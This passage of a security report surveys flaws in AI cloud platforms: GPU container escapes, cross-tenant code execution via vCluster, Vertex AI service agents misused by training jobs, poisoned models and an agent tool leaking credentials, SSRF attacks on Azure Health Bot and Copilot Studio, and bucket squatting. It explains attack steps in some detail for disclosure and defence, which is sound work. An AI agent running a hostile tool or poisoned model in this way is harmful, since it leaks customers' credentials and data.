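NVIDIA had released a fix for NVIDIAScape in July 2025, so providers should have patched it by the time of the survey. The testers built a container image that would leave a harmless marker if the toolkit's hook loaded code from it. On multiple providers, the test escaped the container and gained root access to the host machine.

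That machine was virtual, and the testers did not try to break out of it. Nanos and colleagues present the setup as a good example of layered protection. It would not have protected other tenants on the same virtual machine, and the report doesn't make clear whether there were any. In the opening summary, they also claim breakouts from virtual machines, but they describe none in the detailed account.

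Version checks also found other outdated software. One low-rated provider failed all four checks shown in the report, including those for Docker and for runc, the program that starts containers. Its Docker version had a known flaw that could let a malicious container run code as root on the host. Azure's Kubernetes service passed the checks for runc and the NVIDIA toolkit, but the driver was out of date in the environments SemiAnalysis tested. A provider's overall rating is therefore not a reliable measure of how secure any one cluster is.

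### From ordinary faults to running code across tenants

The most serious finding involved vCluster, open-source software that makes part of a Kubernetes cluster look like a complete cluster. It gives each tenant a separate control plane, but this provider used its Shared Nodes mode, in which tenants' containers run on the same nodes of the underlying cluster.

Logged in to their own account, the testers could see other tenants' *namespaces*, the named divisions of a Kubernetes cluster, along with labels and details of the physical machines. This prompted them to look further. They found that the software was more than two years out of date and that the network rules that should have blocked traffic between tenants by default weren't working properly. The *kubelet*, the agent that starts and manages containers on each node, was also reachable from the public internet.

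These faults offered three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in its containers. The testers demonstrated one of them in an afternoon. The provider set up a second account for them, and they ran code there from their first account. As with Wiz's test at Replicate, this is good evidence if the second account had no special settings, and the report mentions none.

One of the real neighbours was a company that sells access to open-weight models, both directly and through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many model providers. The company's users had no relationship with the badly run cluster and probably didn't know their prompts went there. Nanos and colleagues say any tenant could have exposed those users' information with a trivial exploit.

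An attacker who controlled that company's containers could also have changed the models' answers. This matters more now that many people use models through coding agents, which can run commands from an answer without asking. The attacker could then use an altered answer to take over a programmer's computer. The testers describe this as a possible consequence and did not attempt it.

The provider took several months and repeated reminders to repair the cluster, mostly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

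### vCluster's reply

The company that makes vCluster accepted the findings and blamed the provider's choices. In *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (10 September 2026), it says its documentation tells operators not to use Shared Nodes for this purpose. It considers that mode suitable for *soft isolation*, which separates tenants by software rules on shared machines and assumes the tenants aren't hostile, as with teams within one company. For *hard isolation*, which has to hold against a hostile tenant, it recommends Private Nodes, a mode that gives each tenant separate machines.

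vCluster also makes a useful technical point. A separate control plane stops tenants from interfering with each other's Kubernetes settings, but it does nothing about a container escape on a node they share. Even Private Nodes need a separate network for each tenant. Providers often understand the need for separate control planes, it says, and then rely on rules to keep the workloads apart.

Timing may partly explain the provider's mistake. Private Nodes, the recommended mode, became generally available only in August 2025. If the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as the rest of its software, it dated from mid-2024 or earlier. The provider could still have given each tenant a separate ordinary cluster, or upgraded later, so the timing doesn't excuse the design. But it does suggest that some operators built their services on vCluster before it had a suitable mode for them.

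vCluster's own history supports this. The company says it designed the software in 2021 for large companies' internal use. CoreWeave, now a major GPU cloud, used it with Shared Nodes in an early service and eventually had to build a Kubernetes service of its own to get stronger separation.

The company sells related products to GPU clouds, so it has an obvious interest in recommending Private Nodes. But its advice agrees with SemiAnalysis's published criteria, and it helped the provider move to a safer design before the report came out. It also concedes that every kind of isolation can fail if misconfigured.

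### Patching and separation

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if one mistake, such as a missed update or a wrong setting, immediately exposes other tenants. Their examples include containers as the only barrier between customers, shared Kubernetes control planes, and machines given to a new tenant without a fresh installation. They consider virtual machines on shared hardware less worrying, but still risky as the only barrier.

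They first recommend a dependable system for installing updates. Only a handful of the providers they tested tracked security bulletins automatically, and most of the rest updated on a fixed schedule, monthly or slower. They also urge providers to join an NVIDIA programme that gives advance notice of flaws, so that a fix is ready the day a flaw becomes public. Second, they recommend that providers stop relying on any single barrier. Providers should not separate tenants only by containers or namespaces, should block tenant access to management networks and smart network cards, and should configure InfiniBand keys correctly.

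Updates would have prevented the escapes that SemiAnalysis demonstrated in 2026, and they take less work than redesigning a service. They could not have protected DigitalOcean or Replicate from a flaw that NVIDIA hadn't yet fixed. Those two platforms needed nodes that held credentials only for the workloads running on them.

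## Google Vertex AI: what a training job, a model or an agent could do with the platform's own permissions

Many of the providers SemiAnalysis tested had missed updates or made configuration mistakes. On Google's Vertex AI, researchers instead used permissions that Google grants by default. They could use a training job, a deployed model or an AI agent to read data that the person who started it had no right to see. Most of this data belonged to the same customer, and some belonged to Google.

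Google renamed Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026, according to a post on Google Cloud Security Community, so its current documentation uses the new name for the same services.

### Whose permissions a job uses

Google Cloud customers keep their files, databases and models in *projects*, along with the rules about who may use them. When the clinic trains its letter summariser on Vertex AI, the training program runs in a *tenant project*, a separate project that Google owns and dedicates to the clinic's project. The program therefore needs access to the clinic's own project to read the letters.

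Vertex AI acts inside a customer's project through a *service agent*, a service identity that Google creates and manages. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, a job acts with the permissions of its own identity, not those of the person who created it. One practical reason is that a job may still be running long after that person has logged off.

Google automatically gives each new service agent a standard role in the project. The role for custom training code allows reading and writing all the project's files in Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service, and its tables in BigQuery, Google's database for large datasets. Google presumably made the default this broad because it can't know in advance which files a job will need.

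Any code inside the job can use the same permissions by requesting temporary credentials from the metadata service, which returns the service agent's. Suppose a clinic employee may start training jobs but may not open the billing records in the same project. The employee can write a training program that copies the billing table, and Google's systems will allow the request because the service agent may read that table. Security researchers call this a *confused deputy* attack, because a program with broad permissions uses them on behalf of somebody who lacks them.

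### The custom job

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, describes this kind of attack on Vertex AI's *custom jobs*, which run a customer's own training code. The researchers submitted a container image that opened a connection through which they could run commands. This let them act as the service agent for custom code. They collected its credentials from the metadata service, along with the machine's setup script.

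With those credentials they could list every service identity in the project, read and write all its storage, delete storage buckets (the top-level folders of Cloud Storage) and open every BigQuery table. They had needed only the permission to create a custom job.

The set-up script contained details of Google's internal repositories of container images, and the researchers used these details to download images that their original account could not fetch. They couldn't determine how much they could access, because Google grants access to a whole repository at a time.

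The stolen credentials may have been less powerful than the service agent's list of permissions suggests. The list included permission to obtain credentials for other service identities, which could have given an attacker still wider rights. In *Double Agent*, a study for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) tested the same service agent on another Vertex AI feature and found that Google blocked this with a *scope*, a limit on which Google services will accept the credentials. But they ran their test more than a year later, so it doesn't settle what was possible in 2024.

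### The deployed model

For its second finding, Unit 42 imagined a data scientist who downloads a poisoned model from a public site and deploys it on Vertex AI without knowing what it contains. The researchers acted as both the attacker and the data scientist in a test project.

The researchers exported an ordinary model and found that its files specified the container image that would run it. They substituted their own image, re-imported the model and deployed it. Their code then ran under an identity that Vertex AI uses to serve predictions, which could read resources in the tenant project but not change them.

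The tenant project contained three Kubernetes clusters, and the researchers could use the identity to get credentials for them because Google had linked its cloud permissions to those in Kubernetes. They could not create, delete or run anything in the clusters, but they could list the pods, see which images those pods used, and download the images with the identity's own credentials. This worked for their own deployments and for those that other teams had made in the same project.

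When a customer fine-tunes a large language model on Vertex AI, Google stores the result as an *adapter*, a set of additional weights used with the original model. Google's web console had disabled the export button for these models, so copying them took an extra step. The tenant project's storage held the files of every deployed model, including adapters, and the identity could copy them. The researchers confirmed what they had taken by matching ID numbers in the folder names to models in their own project.

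Unit 42 warns that an attacker could use stolen adapters to replicate a company's tuning. The attacker would also need the original model, which the researchers don't report obtaining. That is a serious obstacle only if Google keeps the model private instead of letting anyone download it.

The finding matters less for people already on the team because, according to Google Cloud, users with access to a project's models share control of them and can change or delete a model that a colleague registered. An outsider would gain that access as soon as somebody on the team deployed the poisoned model.

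### What Google fixed

Unit 42 reports that Google fixed both issues but doesn't describe the fixes. SC Media also reported the flaws as fixed, based on Unit 42's account.

Google's documentation, which now uses the platform's new name, suggests that the fix for custom jobs was narrow. Google warns there that permission to create a custom job is "highly privileged" and effectively gives editor-level access to services such as Cloud Storage and BigQuery. Unit 42 had reported nearly the same thing as a vulnerability. Google may have blocked access to its internal images or removed some permissions, but by default a custom job can still do much more than the person who started it.

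The documentation is more reassuring about deployed models. Google Cloud says the default identity can read the model files the platform provides for it, and tells developers not to rely on it for anything else. This doesn't quite rule out other access, but Unit 42 was able to use the identity for much more than the documented purpose.

### An agent with a hostile tool

In 2026 the same research group studied AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to use. The tools are ordinary code, and a Vertex AI service called Agent Engine runs both the agent and its tools for the customer.

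Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service and returned them in its answer. Any request to the agent triggered the tool. The researchers had written the tool themselves, so they didn't have to trick the language model. A company would face the same risk if it deployed an agent built by someone else.

The credentials belonged to another service agent, the one for the Reasoning Engine, which is Google's name for the software that runs agents. They let the researchers read every file in the customer project's Cloud Storage. The storage permissions Unit 42 reports allow listing and reading files but not changing them.

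The same credentials gave access to image repositories in Google's own infrastructure that an ordinary customer account could not open. The researchers downloaded images that form the core of the Reasoning Engine and found others they hadn't known about. An attacker could study the images for further flaws.

In the tenant project's storage, the researchers found the files Google had used to deploy their agent. They tried to open a restricted internal bucket named in one set of build instructions, but Google's systems denied them access. Another file held the agent's code in pickle format. The researchers loaded it in a contained environment and found more of Google's proprietary source code. They note that someone who could alter this file might be able to run code in the agent, but they didn't test this.

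The credentials' scope also covered Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar, and customers could not narrow it. But a scope only allows requests to a service, and the identity still needs separate permission to read anyone's email. Google doesn't grant that permission by default, and Unit 42 accepts that this is an effective barrier.

### Which boundaries the researchers crossed

| Test | Within the customer's project | Into Google's systems | Into another customer's property |
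|---|---|---|---|
| Custom job, 2024 | Gained broad rights over files and tables from permission to create a job | Downloaded restricted images | Not shown |
| Deployed model, 2024 | Copied the project's other models and adapters | Read clusters and storage in the tenant project | Not shown |
| Deployed agent, 2026 | Could read all files in Cloud Storage | Downloaded restricted images and read deployment files | Not shown |

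The third column is easy to misread because of tenant projects. Google owns these projects but dedicates each one to a particular customer's project or deployment. Code that gains access to a tenant project has therefore entered Google's systems, but it has not necessarily gained any access to other customers' resources.

The restricted images are more worrying because they are part of Google's production software. If an attacker could have replaced one, other customers' agents might have run the attacker's code, much as could have happened through Hugging Face's shared registry. When Unit 42 raised this possibility with Google's security team, Google replied that the service agent cannot alter production images because of controls that nobody can override. Unit 42 accepted this but doesn't describe a test of its own. The published evidence shows that a customer's agent could reach Google's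 resources, but not that it could reach another customer's.

Other faults in Google's AI services did affect people outside one project. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, Google discovered in September 2025 that a fault had sent a limited number of answers from some third-party models to the wrong recipients, presumably including other customers. A 2026 flaw in Vertex AI's software, which Google describes as cross-tenant, involved guessable storage names.

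### Replacing the default identity

After the agent study, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses service agents. It also changed the process for deploying agents, so the researchers' code may no longer work as published. Unit 42 doesn't report whether Google stopped the service agent from reading the restricted images.

Google's main advice was to replace the default identity with a *custom service account*, an identity that the customer creates and controls. The clinic could run its training job under an account that can read only the folder of letters. This would limit a theft, as a narrow key would on SAP AI Core.

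Google Cloud allows at most 20 custom service accounts per project in each region for each service, so a company with many different jobs may have to run several under the same account. When a model processes a large batch of data at once, Vertex AI still uses the service agent to reach Cloud Storage and BigQuery, even if the customer has chosen a custom account.

A bigger weakness is that the person starting a job can choose not to use the custom account. Google's technical definition of a custom job, in a copy published by Rust Digger, shows that users need permission to act as any account they name, but if they name none, the job runs as the service agent. The clinic employee who wants the billing records could leave the field blank. A custom account therefore protects the clinic from hostile code in a job that an honest colleague has set up properly. To stop the employee, administrators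 also have to restrict who can create jobs or reduce what the service agent can do.

Google now recommends that agents use an *agent identity*. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* describes this as an identity that belongs to one agent, whereas agents in a project otherwise share the service agent. By default, it gives an agent access to its own logs, conversations and memories, and to the models it needs, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. This is a much better starting point for an agent that doesn't need to read the project's files. But the service agent remains the default for customers who use the shared accounts, according to a newer version of Google's set-up guide.

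Separate projects offer some protection whichever identity a job uses. A service agent's automatic role applies only to its own project, and a customer has to grant it access to any other. In 2024 Unit 42 advised companies to keep testing apart from live systems. If the clinic tested public models in a project with no patient data, a poisoned model would have access to little valuable data.

### A flaw or a documented choice?

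In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson described two more ways to take over a service agent, both of which gave the attacker wider rights within a single project. Google stated its position most clearly in response to their work.

The first required permission to update an existing agent. Shparaga and Hasson hid code in a currency conversion tool, and when somebody used the tool, the code gave the pair access to the machine. They could then use the service agent to read the project's chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and files in Cloud Storage.

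The second involved Ray, a software library that spreads work over many machines. Vertex AI has a Viewer role for people who only need read access. When a Viewer opened the page for a Ray cluster, Google's console showed a link to a root command line on the cluster's main machine. From there, the Viewer could collect the custom-code service agent's credentials and use them to read and write data in Cloud Storage and BigQuery.

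Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team to decide whether to change anything.

There is a reasonable case for Google's defaults. A training job is useless if it can't read its data, and a service that started with no access would frustrate many new customers. Google also treats the project as the main unit of control, and customers can't set permissions below the project level for most Vertex AI resources. An administrator who lets someone run any code under a powerful identity has in effect given that person the identity's permissions, and Google now says so in its documentation.

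Unit 42 calls broad default permissions "a dangerous security flaw by design" and argues that people may miss the security consequences of even documented behaviour. Unit 42's parent company and XM Cyber both sell products that address such risks, so they have an interest in treating these defaults as serious. But they are right that an administrator would not expect permission to start a training job to include permission to delete the company's storage.

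Google's position is most defensible for custom jobs, because permission to run arbitrary code is obviously powerful and the documentation describes the access that comes with it. It is weakest for the Viewer role, which companies give to people they don't trust to make changes. A warning elsewhere in the documentation doesn't make it sensible for that role to include root access. Customer documentation also can't justify letting customers' code read Google's restricted images, because securing those images is part of protecting Google's own systems.

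Google has not treated these cases consistently either. In 2024 it reportedly treated the custom-job finding as a vulnerability and fixed it. Just over a year later, it said that a route to the same service agent that required fewer permissions was intended behaviour.

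## Microsoft's hosted AI services: making the platform send requests to its own internal addresses

Researchers had to get code running on Google's machines to misuse Vertex AI's permissions, but on several of Microsoft's AI services they only had to give the platform a web address, and Microsoft's own server sent the request for them.

In many AI services, the customer supplies an address and the provider's server fetches data from it. For example, a chatbot may look up an appointment in a clinic's booking system, or a training service may import a dataset from a website. In *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), an attacker uses such a feature to make the server send a request that the provider never intended, usually to an internal system that outsiders can't contact. The internal system responds because the request comes from a trusted machine. In the worst form, which Orca Security calls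 full or non-blind SSRF, the server also returns the whole response to the attacker.

### Why the metadata service is the usual target

At Hugging Face, Wiz reached the metadata service from inside a pod. An attacker can also reach it through server-side request forgery (SSRF), without running code on the machine.

According to Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service*, any program on an Azure virtual machine can query the metadata service without a password. Microsoft warns that the service is "not a channel for sensitive data", but the service also issues the machine's access tokens, which are temporary credentials.

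If a customer rents the machine, a stolen token exposes that customer's resources. On a hosted AI service, the machine is Microsoft's and the token represents the service, which may have to create and manage databases or other resources for all its customers. Azure groups resources into *subscriptions*. If Microsoft keeps many customers' resources in one of its own subscriptions, a single token can give access to all of them.

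Microsoft has had a defence against forged requests since 2020, according to Orca. It relies on *headers*, lines of extra information sent with a web request. A request to the metadata service must include a header that ordinary web requests lack, and must not include another header that software commonly adds when it forwards a request for somebody else. These rules work well if an attacker can choose the request's address but not its headers.

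### Orca's findings in 2022

Between October and December 2022, Orca Security found server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws in four Azure services, two of which an attacker could exploit without an Azure account. Azure Machine Learning, which customers use to train and run models, was the only AI service among the four. Orca found that any logged-in user could enter a web address on the service's data-import page and make the server fetch it and return the contents. In its published example, Orca had the server fetch Orca's own public website. Orca reported the flaw on 2 December, and Microsoft fixed it on 20 December.

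Orca could not reach the metadata service through any of the four flaws and credited Microsoft's protections with preventing it. Microsoft (2023) called all four low risk, said they could not have given access to other customers' data, and fixed them with stricter checks on the addresses.

Such checks are easy to get wrong. Microsoft fixed one of the four services, API Management, on 16 November. Tenable's *Uncovering 3 Azure API Management Vulnerabilities* describes how another research team found a way around the fix and reported it on 21 December.

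### Health Bot: a token that covered other customers

Azure Health Bot lets healthcare organisations build chatbots for patients and staff. Its Data Connections feature lets a bot retrieve information from outside sources, such as a patient portal. Researchers at the security company Tenable used this feature to get one of Microsoft's own tokens (*Compromising Microsoft's AI Healthcare Chatbot Service*, 2024).

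Health Bot had a filter that blocked many internal addresses, including the metadata service's. The researchers therefore entered the address of a server they controlled, which the filter allowed. When Health Bot contacted it, their server replied with a *redirect*, a standard web response that gives another address for the requested page. The redirect gave the metadata service's address, and Health Bot followed it without applying the filter again. NVIDIA's container toolkit had the same kind of flaw in how it handled file paths.

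A redirect doesn't supply the special header, so the researchers must also have been able to set headers. Tenable doesn't explain this step, but it says a later flaw was less serious because it gave no control over headers. Customers often need to set headers because many data sources expect a password or key in one.

The researchers obtained a token for Azure's management interface, which software uses to list and change cloud resources. They used it to find a subscription internal to Microsoft and list its contents, which included hundreds of resources belonging to other customers. They stopped there and reported the flaw on 17 June 2024.

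This was a cross-tenant break, though the researchers saw only a list of other customers' resources. Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Health Bot Server-Side Request Forgery (Data Connection Endpoints)* (2024) says the token allowed "management" of those resources, but listing them requires only read permission. Tenable asked a week later whether it could continue testing, and Microsoft asked it to remain paused. Stopping was the right decision on a service that may handle patients' information, but it means outsiders don't know everything the token allowed.

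By 2 July, Microsoft had changed Data Connections to refuse all redirects. The researchers then found nearly the same flaw in another Health Bot feature, which checked connections to servers using FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. They reported it on 9 July, and a fix was available by 12 July. They could reach some internal systems through this flaw, but they could not directly query the metadata service because they had no control over the request headers. Microsoft said this second flaw gave no cross-tenant access.

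Microsoft published the first flaw as CVE-2024-38109 on 13 August, with a severity of 9.1 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Powered Azure Health Bot Service* (2024). Tenable knew of no evidence that attackers had used either flaw.

### Copilot Studio: a token and a shared database

Companies use Copilot Studio to build their own AI assistants. A customer can set an assistant to send a web request when a user types a certain phrase, and can choose the request's headers. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how researchers used this feature to send requests to Microsoft's internal systems.

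The filter blocked the metadata service's address, the same address written in another form, and a domain name that pointed to it, but it did not block a redirect.

The metadata service still refused the request, because Copilot Studio had automatically added the forbidden forwarding header. The researchers found they could put line breaks in a header's value. Web software uses line breaks to tell where the headers end, so the extra ones pushed the forwarding header into the body of the request, where the metadata service ignored it. They could add the required header in the normal way, so the request got past both of Microsoft's rules.

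The researchers used the resulting token to find an internal database in Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database service, and obtain its master keys. The database's firewall accepted connections only from Microsoft's own infrastructure. Copilot Studio ran on that infrastructure, so the researchers sent their database request through it too and received a valid response. The keys allowed reading and writing, but Tenable doesn't report changing any data.

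The evidence of cross-tenant access is weaker here than for Health Bot. The researchers repeated the test from several tenants and confirmed that they shared the same infrastructure, but no other customer's information appeared immediately accessible. An attacker who altered a shared internal database might well have affected other customers, though Tenable says it doesn't know how extensive the damage could have been.

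Tenable reported the flaw on 21 June 2024 and a possible way around the protections on 2 July, according to its advisory, *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024). The advisory lists versions before 31 July as affected. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 6 August, and Tenable complained that it had done so without proper coordination. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Led to Information Disclosure* identifies the flaw as CVE-2024-38206, with a severity score of 8.5.

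The redirect trick had also worked in Azure AI Studio and Azure ML Studio, where it let Tenable's researchers read a monitoring page that listed other machines on the internal network. Four Microsoft AI products therefore had the same flaw, which suggests that Microsoft had no shared, reliable way of checking addresses.

### Similar flaws in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft has since disclosed three more SSRF flaws in its AI services. Two were in Azure OpenAI, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and one was in Azure AI Search, which indexes customers' documents for search.

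| Service | Published | Severity | Access an attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 10.0 | No login |
| Azure OpenAI | 2 July 2026 | 9.9 | Basic permissions |
| Azure AI Search | 23 July 2026 | 8.5 | Basic permissions |

A Microsoft employee found the first flaw, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025). The US agency CISA judged that attackers could have automated an attack, according to MITRE's entry in the public catalogue of flaws, *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025). Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) and *Azure AI Search Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) cover the other two flaws. Microsoft had fixed all three before publication and recorded no attacks.

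The advisories give no technical details. Based on their scores, each flaw could affect systems beyond the faulty component, but those could be other customers' resources or only Microsoft's internal systems. Still, Microsoft published advisories for flaws that required no customer action, which cloud companies often don't do.

OpenAI had a similar flaw in ChatGPT, part of which ran on Azure. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that researcher Jacob Krut found it while building a custom GPT with "Actions", a feature that contacts outside services. As in the Copilot Studio case, he used a redirect and supplied the required header through a customer setting, according to BeyondMachines. He obtained a token that could have given access to OpenAI's Azure infrastructure, but SecurityWeek doesn't report that he used it. OpenAI quickly fixed the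 flaw.

Some SSRF flaws don't threaten other tenants. Zenity Labs' *The Power of One SSRF Vulnerability* describes a flaw in the software that connects Copilot Studio and related products to SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. An employee could build an assistant that sent a colleague's SharePoint token to an outside server once the colleague had approved the connection. The token let the employee act as that colleague, so the damage stayed within one organisation. Microsoft fixed the flaw in December 2024.

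### Why confining models doesn't help

In Tenable's attacks, the program that sent the forged requests was Microsoft's own and ran with Microsoft's permissions. Strengthening the barrier around the customer's program, for example by giving each tenant a virtual machine, can protect against container escapes but would not have stopped these attacks. Scanning for malicious models would not have helped either, because there was no model to scan. In the attack on Replicate's queue, Wiz similarly used a connection that Replicate's own software had opened, but Wiz first had to run a hostile program beside that software.

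### Which defences work

The most direct defence is to check every address before the server contacts it, including any it receives in a redirect. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a guide for web developers, advises against following redirects automatically. Refusing all redirects, as Microsoft did for Data Connections, is simpler but breaks any data source that legitimately uses them.

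Every feature that fetches an address needs this check, and developers can easily miss one, as the second Health Bot flaw shows. Microsoft now offers AntiSSRF, a free library that gives developers a common set of checks. It can block internal addresses and forbid particular headers, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft AntiSSRF open-source library helps block server-side request forgery*. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the library's settings for external requests also add the forwarding header by default, so that the metadata service will drop those requests. Copilot Studio already added that header, but Tenable got around it, so a service must also reject line breaks in headers that customers write.

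A network block is more dependable because it acts on the request's actual destination, even if the attacker disguised the address. Microsoft's documentation suggests firewall rules that let only selected programs contact the metadata service. On Copilot Studio, the block would also have needed to cover the internal database and neighbouring machines. A block is harder to apply when the program that fetches addresses needs tokens for its own work. In that case, a provider can move the fetching to a separate machine that has no valuable identity and no route to internal systems.

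Requiring a special header on requests is useful as an extra layer of defense. This requirement helped in Orca's tests and limited the second Health Bot flaw, but it failed on Copilot Studio and ChatGPT, where customers could supply the header themselves.

In November 2025 Microsoft released a stronger check, the Metadata Security Protocol. *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) presents it partly as a defence against SSRF. Software on the virtual machine identifies which program made each metadata request and signs the request if that program has permission. The metadata service rejects unsigned requests.

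This is an improvement, but its default settings do little against SSRF. Microsoft says all users on the machine can still query the metadata service unless the owner sets a narrower list. Even then, if the list includes the program that fetches the addresses customers supply, a forged request still gets a signature because it comes from an approved program. Shaik doesn't say whether Microsoft's own AI services use the protocol.

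Providers should therefore also limit what a stolen token can do. If the identity behind Data Connections had lacked rights over other customers' resources, Tenable's redirect would still have produced a token, but not the list. On Copilot Studio, the identity could obtain a database's master keys, which a program for contacting outside websites has no obvious need for. The part of a hosted service that manages customers' resources needs broad rights, but it can run separately from the part that contacts addresses customers choose.

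## Predictable storage names in managed machine learning services

An attacker who can predict a storage name can create storage with that name in their own account and wait for another customer's files to arrive. In the attacks described so far, the attacker instead sent a model, a training job or a web address into the provider's systems.

### One list of names for a whole cloud

Amazon and Google keep customers' files in buckets, and each cloud has essentially one list of bucket names for all its customers. (Amazon keeps separate lists for a few groups of regions, such as those in China.) If one customer owns a bucket called "test", nobody else can create a bucket with that name. According to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, Amazon's S3 storage service identifies a bucket by its name, so a program that uses the wrong name may read from or write to somebody else's bucket.

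Many cloud services automatically create a storage bucket for the customer's working files. The service needs a bucket name that is probably free and that it can work out again later, so it often combines a fixed prefix with the customer's account or project number and the region (the group of data centres in use). This prevents accidental clashes, but anyone who knows the number can predict the name and create the bucket first, which security researchers call *bucket squatting*.

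A vulnerable service checks whether the bucket exists and creates it only if it doesn't. If the bucket already exists, the service treats it as the customer's. Trying to create the bucket instead would show whether this is true, because Amazon returns different errors depending on whether the caller or somebody else already owns it.

The service fails with an access error unless the squatter has opened the bucket to outsiders. If the bucket is open, the service stores the customer's files there, and the squatter can copy them. Many services also read the files back later, which gives the squatter a chance to change them first.

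### Six Amazon services in 2024

Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* describes how the company's researchers reviewed a few dozen Amazon services and found six with this weakness. They reported five on 16 February 2024 and the sixth two days later.

| Service | Bucket name | What a squatter could do | Fix confirmed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker | sagemaker-REGION-ACCOUNT | Read and alter imported data | 25 March |
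| Glue | aws-glue-assets-ACCOUNT-REGION | Run code in data-processing jobs | 25 March |
| EMR | aws-emr-studio-ACCOUNT-REGION | Put hostile code in notebooks | 16 March |
| CloudFormation | cf-templates-RANDOM-REGION | Alter the instructions for setting up cloud resources | 16 March, completed 26 June |
| Service Catalog | Same as CloudFormation | Alter the same kind of instructions | 26 June |
| CodeStar | aws-codestar-REGION-ACCOUNT | Stop the customer from creating projects | None; Amazon closed it to new customers |

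SageMaker is Amazon's service for training and running models. The flaw affected SageMaker Canvas, which lets business analysts build models without writing code. When a Canvas user imported a dataset, SageMaker wrote it to the predictably named bucket and later read it back. A squatter could therefore have stolen the training data, such as the clinic's patient letters, or changed it so that the resulting model gave wrong answers.

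CloudFormation was the most dangerous case. It sets up cloud resources from a template, and after uploading the template, the user has to fill in several pages before the set-up starts. That gave a program in the squatter's account plenty of time to add a new administrator to the template. If the user had permission to create administrators, CloudFormation would create one for the squatter, who could then take over the user's cloud account.

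For most of these services, the attacker needed only the victim's account number and a region where the victim had not yet used the service. Account numbers are easy to find because Amazon doesn't consider them secret, and Aqua Security got 157,000 results when it searched public GitHub code for text containing them. The unused region was a bigger obstacle, because an attacker could not take a name that the victim already held. But the attacker could claim the name in every unused region, 33 at most, and wait for the victim to start using the service in one of them.

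CloudFormation and Service Catalog used a random 12-character string instead of the account number. The researchers found no way to calculate this string, but they found many customers' strings in public code.

Amazon generally fixed the flaws by no longer letting the service use a bucket that already existed. If the bucket name is taken, the service now adds a random number to it or asks the customer to choose another. An Amazon spokesperson told SC Media that customers didn't need to do anything. When Aqua Security published its findings, Amazon was still finishing its investigation into whether anyone had exploited the flaws, and said it would contact affected customers directly.

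### Reaching the same buckets from inside an account

In 2025 the same researchers found that code already running in a customer's account often did not need to guess bucket names. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* reports that SageMaker's quick set-up created a service identity that could read and write every bucket in the account, including those that other Amazon services depended on.

The researchers demonstrated the attack with a malicious model in Hugging Face's format. SageMaker ran the model's Python file even with *trust_remote_code* off, because that setting controls only Hugging Face's own library. Their code then planted a backdoor in the account's Glue scripts to steal the Glue jobs' credentials the next time the jobs ran.

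This attack moved laterally within one account, much like the misuse of Google's service agents, and did not cross between tenants. But it shows how much damage a poisoned model can do after a customer loads it. Amazon narrowed the permissions that SageMaker gives to new identities and emailed affected customers, who had to correct the permissions on their existing identities themselves.

### The same flaw twice in Google's software kit

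Developers often control Vertex AI through Google's *software development kit* (SDK), a Python library they install on their own machines. Researchers found bucket squatting flaws in two parts of the SDK within a few months.

The first flaw was in Vertex AI Experiments, which developers use to compare versions of a model. If a developer didn't choose a storage bucket, the software development kit (SDK) used one named PROJECT-vertex-staging-REGION without checking who owned it. Amiad explains in *Kicking the Bucket* that saved experiments contain pickle files. An attacker who had already created a bucket with that name could have put hostile code in one of these files, which would have run when an engineer loaded the experiment, perhaps on the engineer's own computer.

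This flaw is CVE-2026-2473, and NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026) lists its severity as 7.7 out of 10. It affected versions from 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.133.0. According to Google Cloud's *Changelog*, Google released version 1.133.0 on 8 January 2026, and from then on developers had to specify a storage location before saving a model to an experiment. Google disclosed the flaw on 20 February. The GCVE record (2026) lists no exploitation.

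Google Cloud told customers that they didn't need to act. This advice is surprising because the flaw was in software on customers' machines, which doesn't normally update itself. Google may also have blocked the attack on its own side, but it mentioned only the new version in its bulletin. In another bulletin published that day, Google told customers to update because of a different flaw in the same kit.

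Amiad found the same mistake in two other Google products. Gemini Enterprise, which lets AI agents use a company's data, copied some of that data through a bucket with a guessable name. A squatter could have read the data or planted text to mislead the agents. Cloud Run, a service for running containers, built its bucket names from details in an application's public web address.

### Swapping a model during upload

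The January fix for Experiments did not cover the part of the kit that uploads finished models, which still used the same naming pattern. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes how Unit 42 exploited it. The team used a language model to search the kit's code for places where it created cloud resources from a customer's details, and says this greatly shortened work that once took days.

Unit 42 tested versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, the newest at the time, and both were vulnerable. The next three releases probably were too, since the changelog shows no relevant fix until 1.144.0. Version 1.140.0 added safeguards and warnings about code in pickle files, but they didn't prevent this attack.

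Suppose the clinic works in a Google project called "riverside-letters" and has never used Vertex AI in Google's London region, europe-west2. An attacker finds the project's name in some public code and creates a bucket called "riverside-letters-vertex-staging-europe-west2" in their own project. The attacker opens the bucket to anyone logged in to Google Cloud, so that the clinic's software can write to it and Vertex AI can read from it. The attacker also sets up a small program that runs whenever a file arrives.

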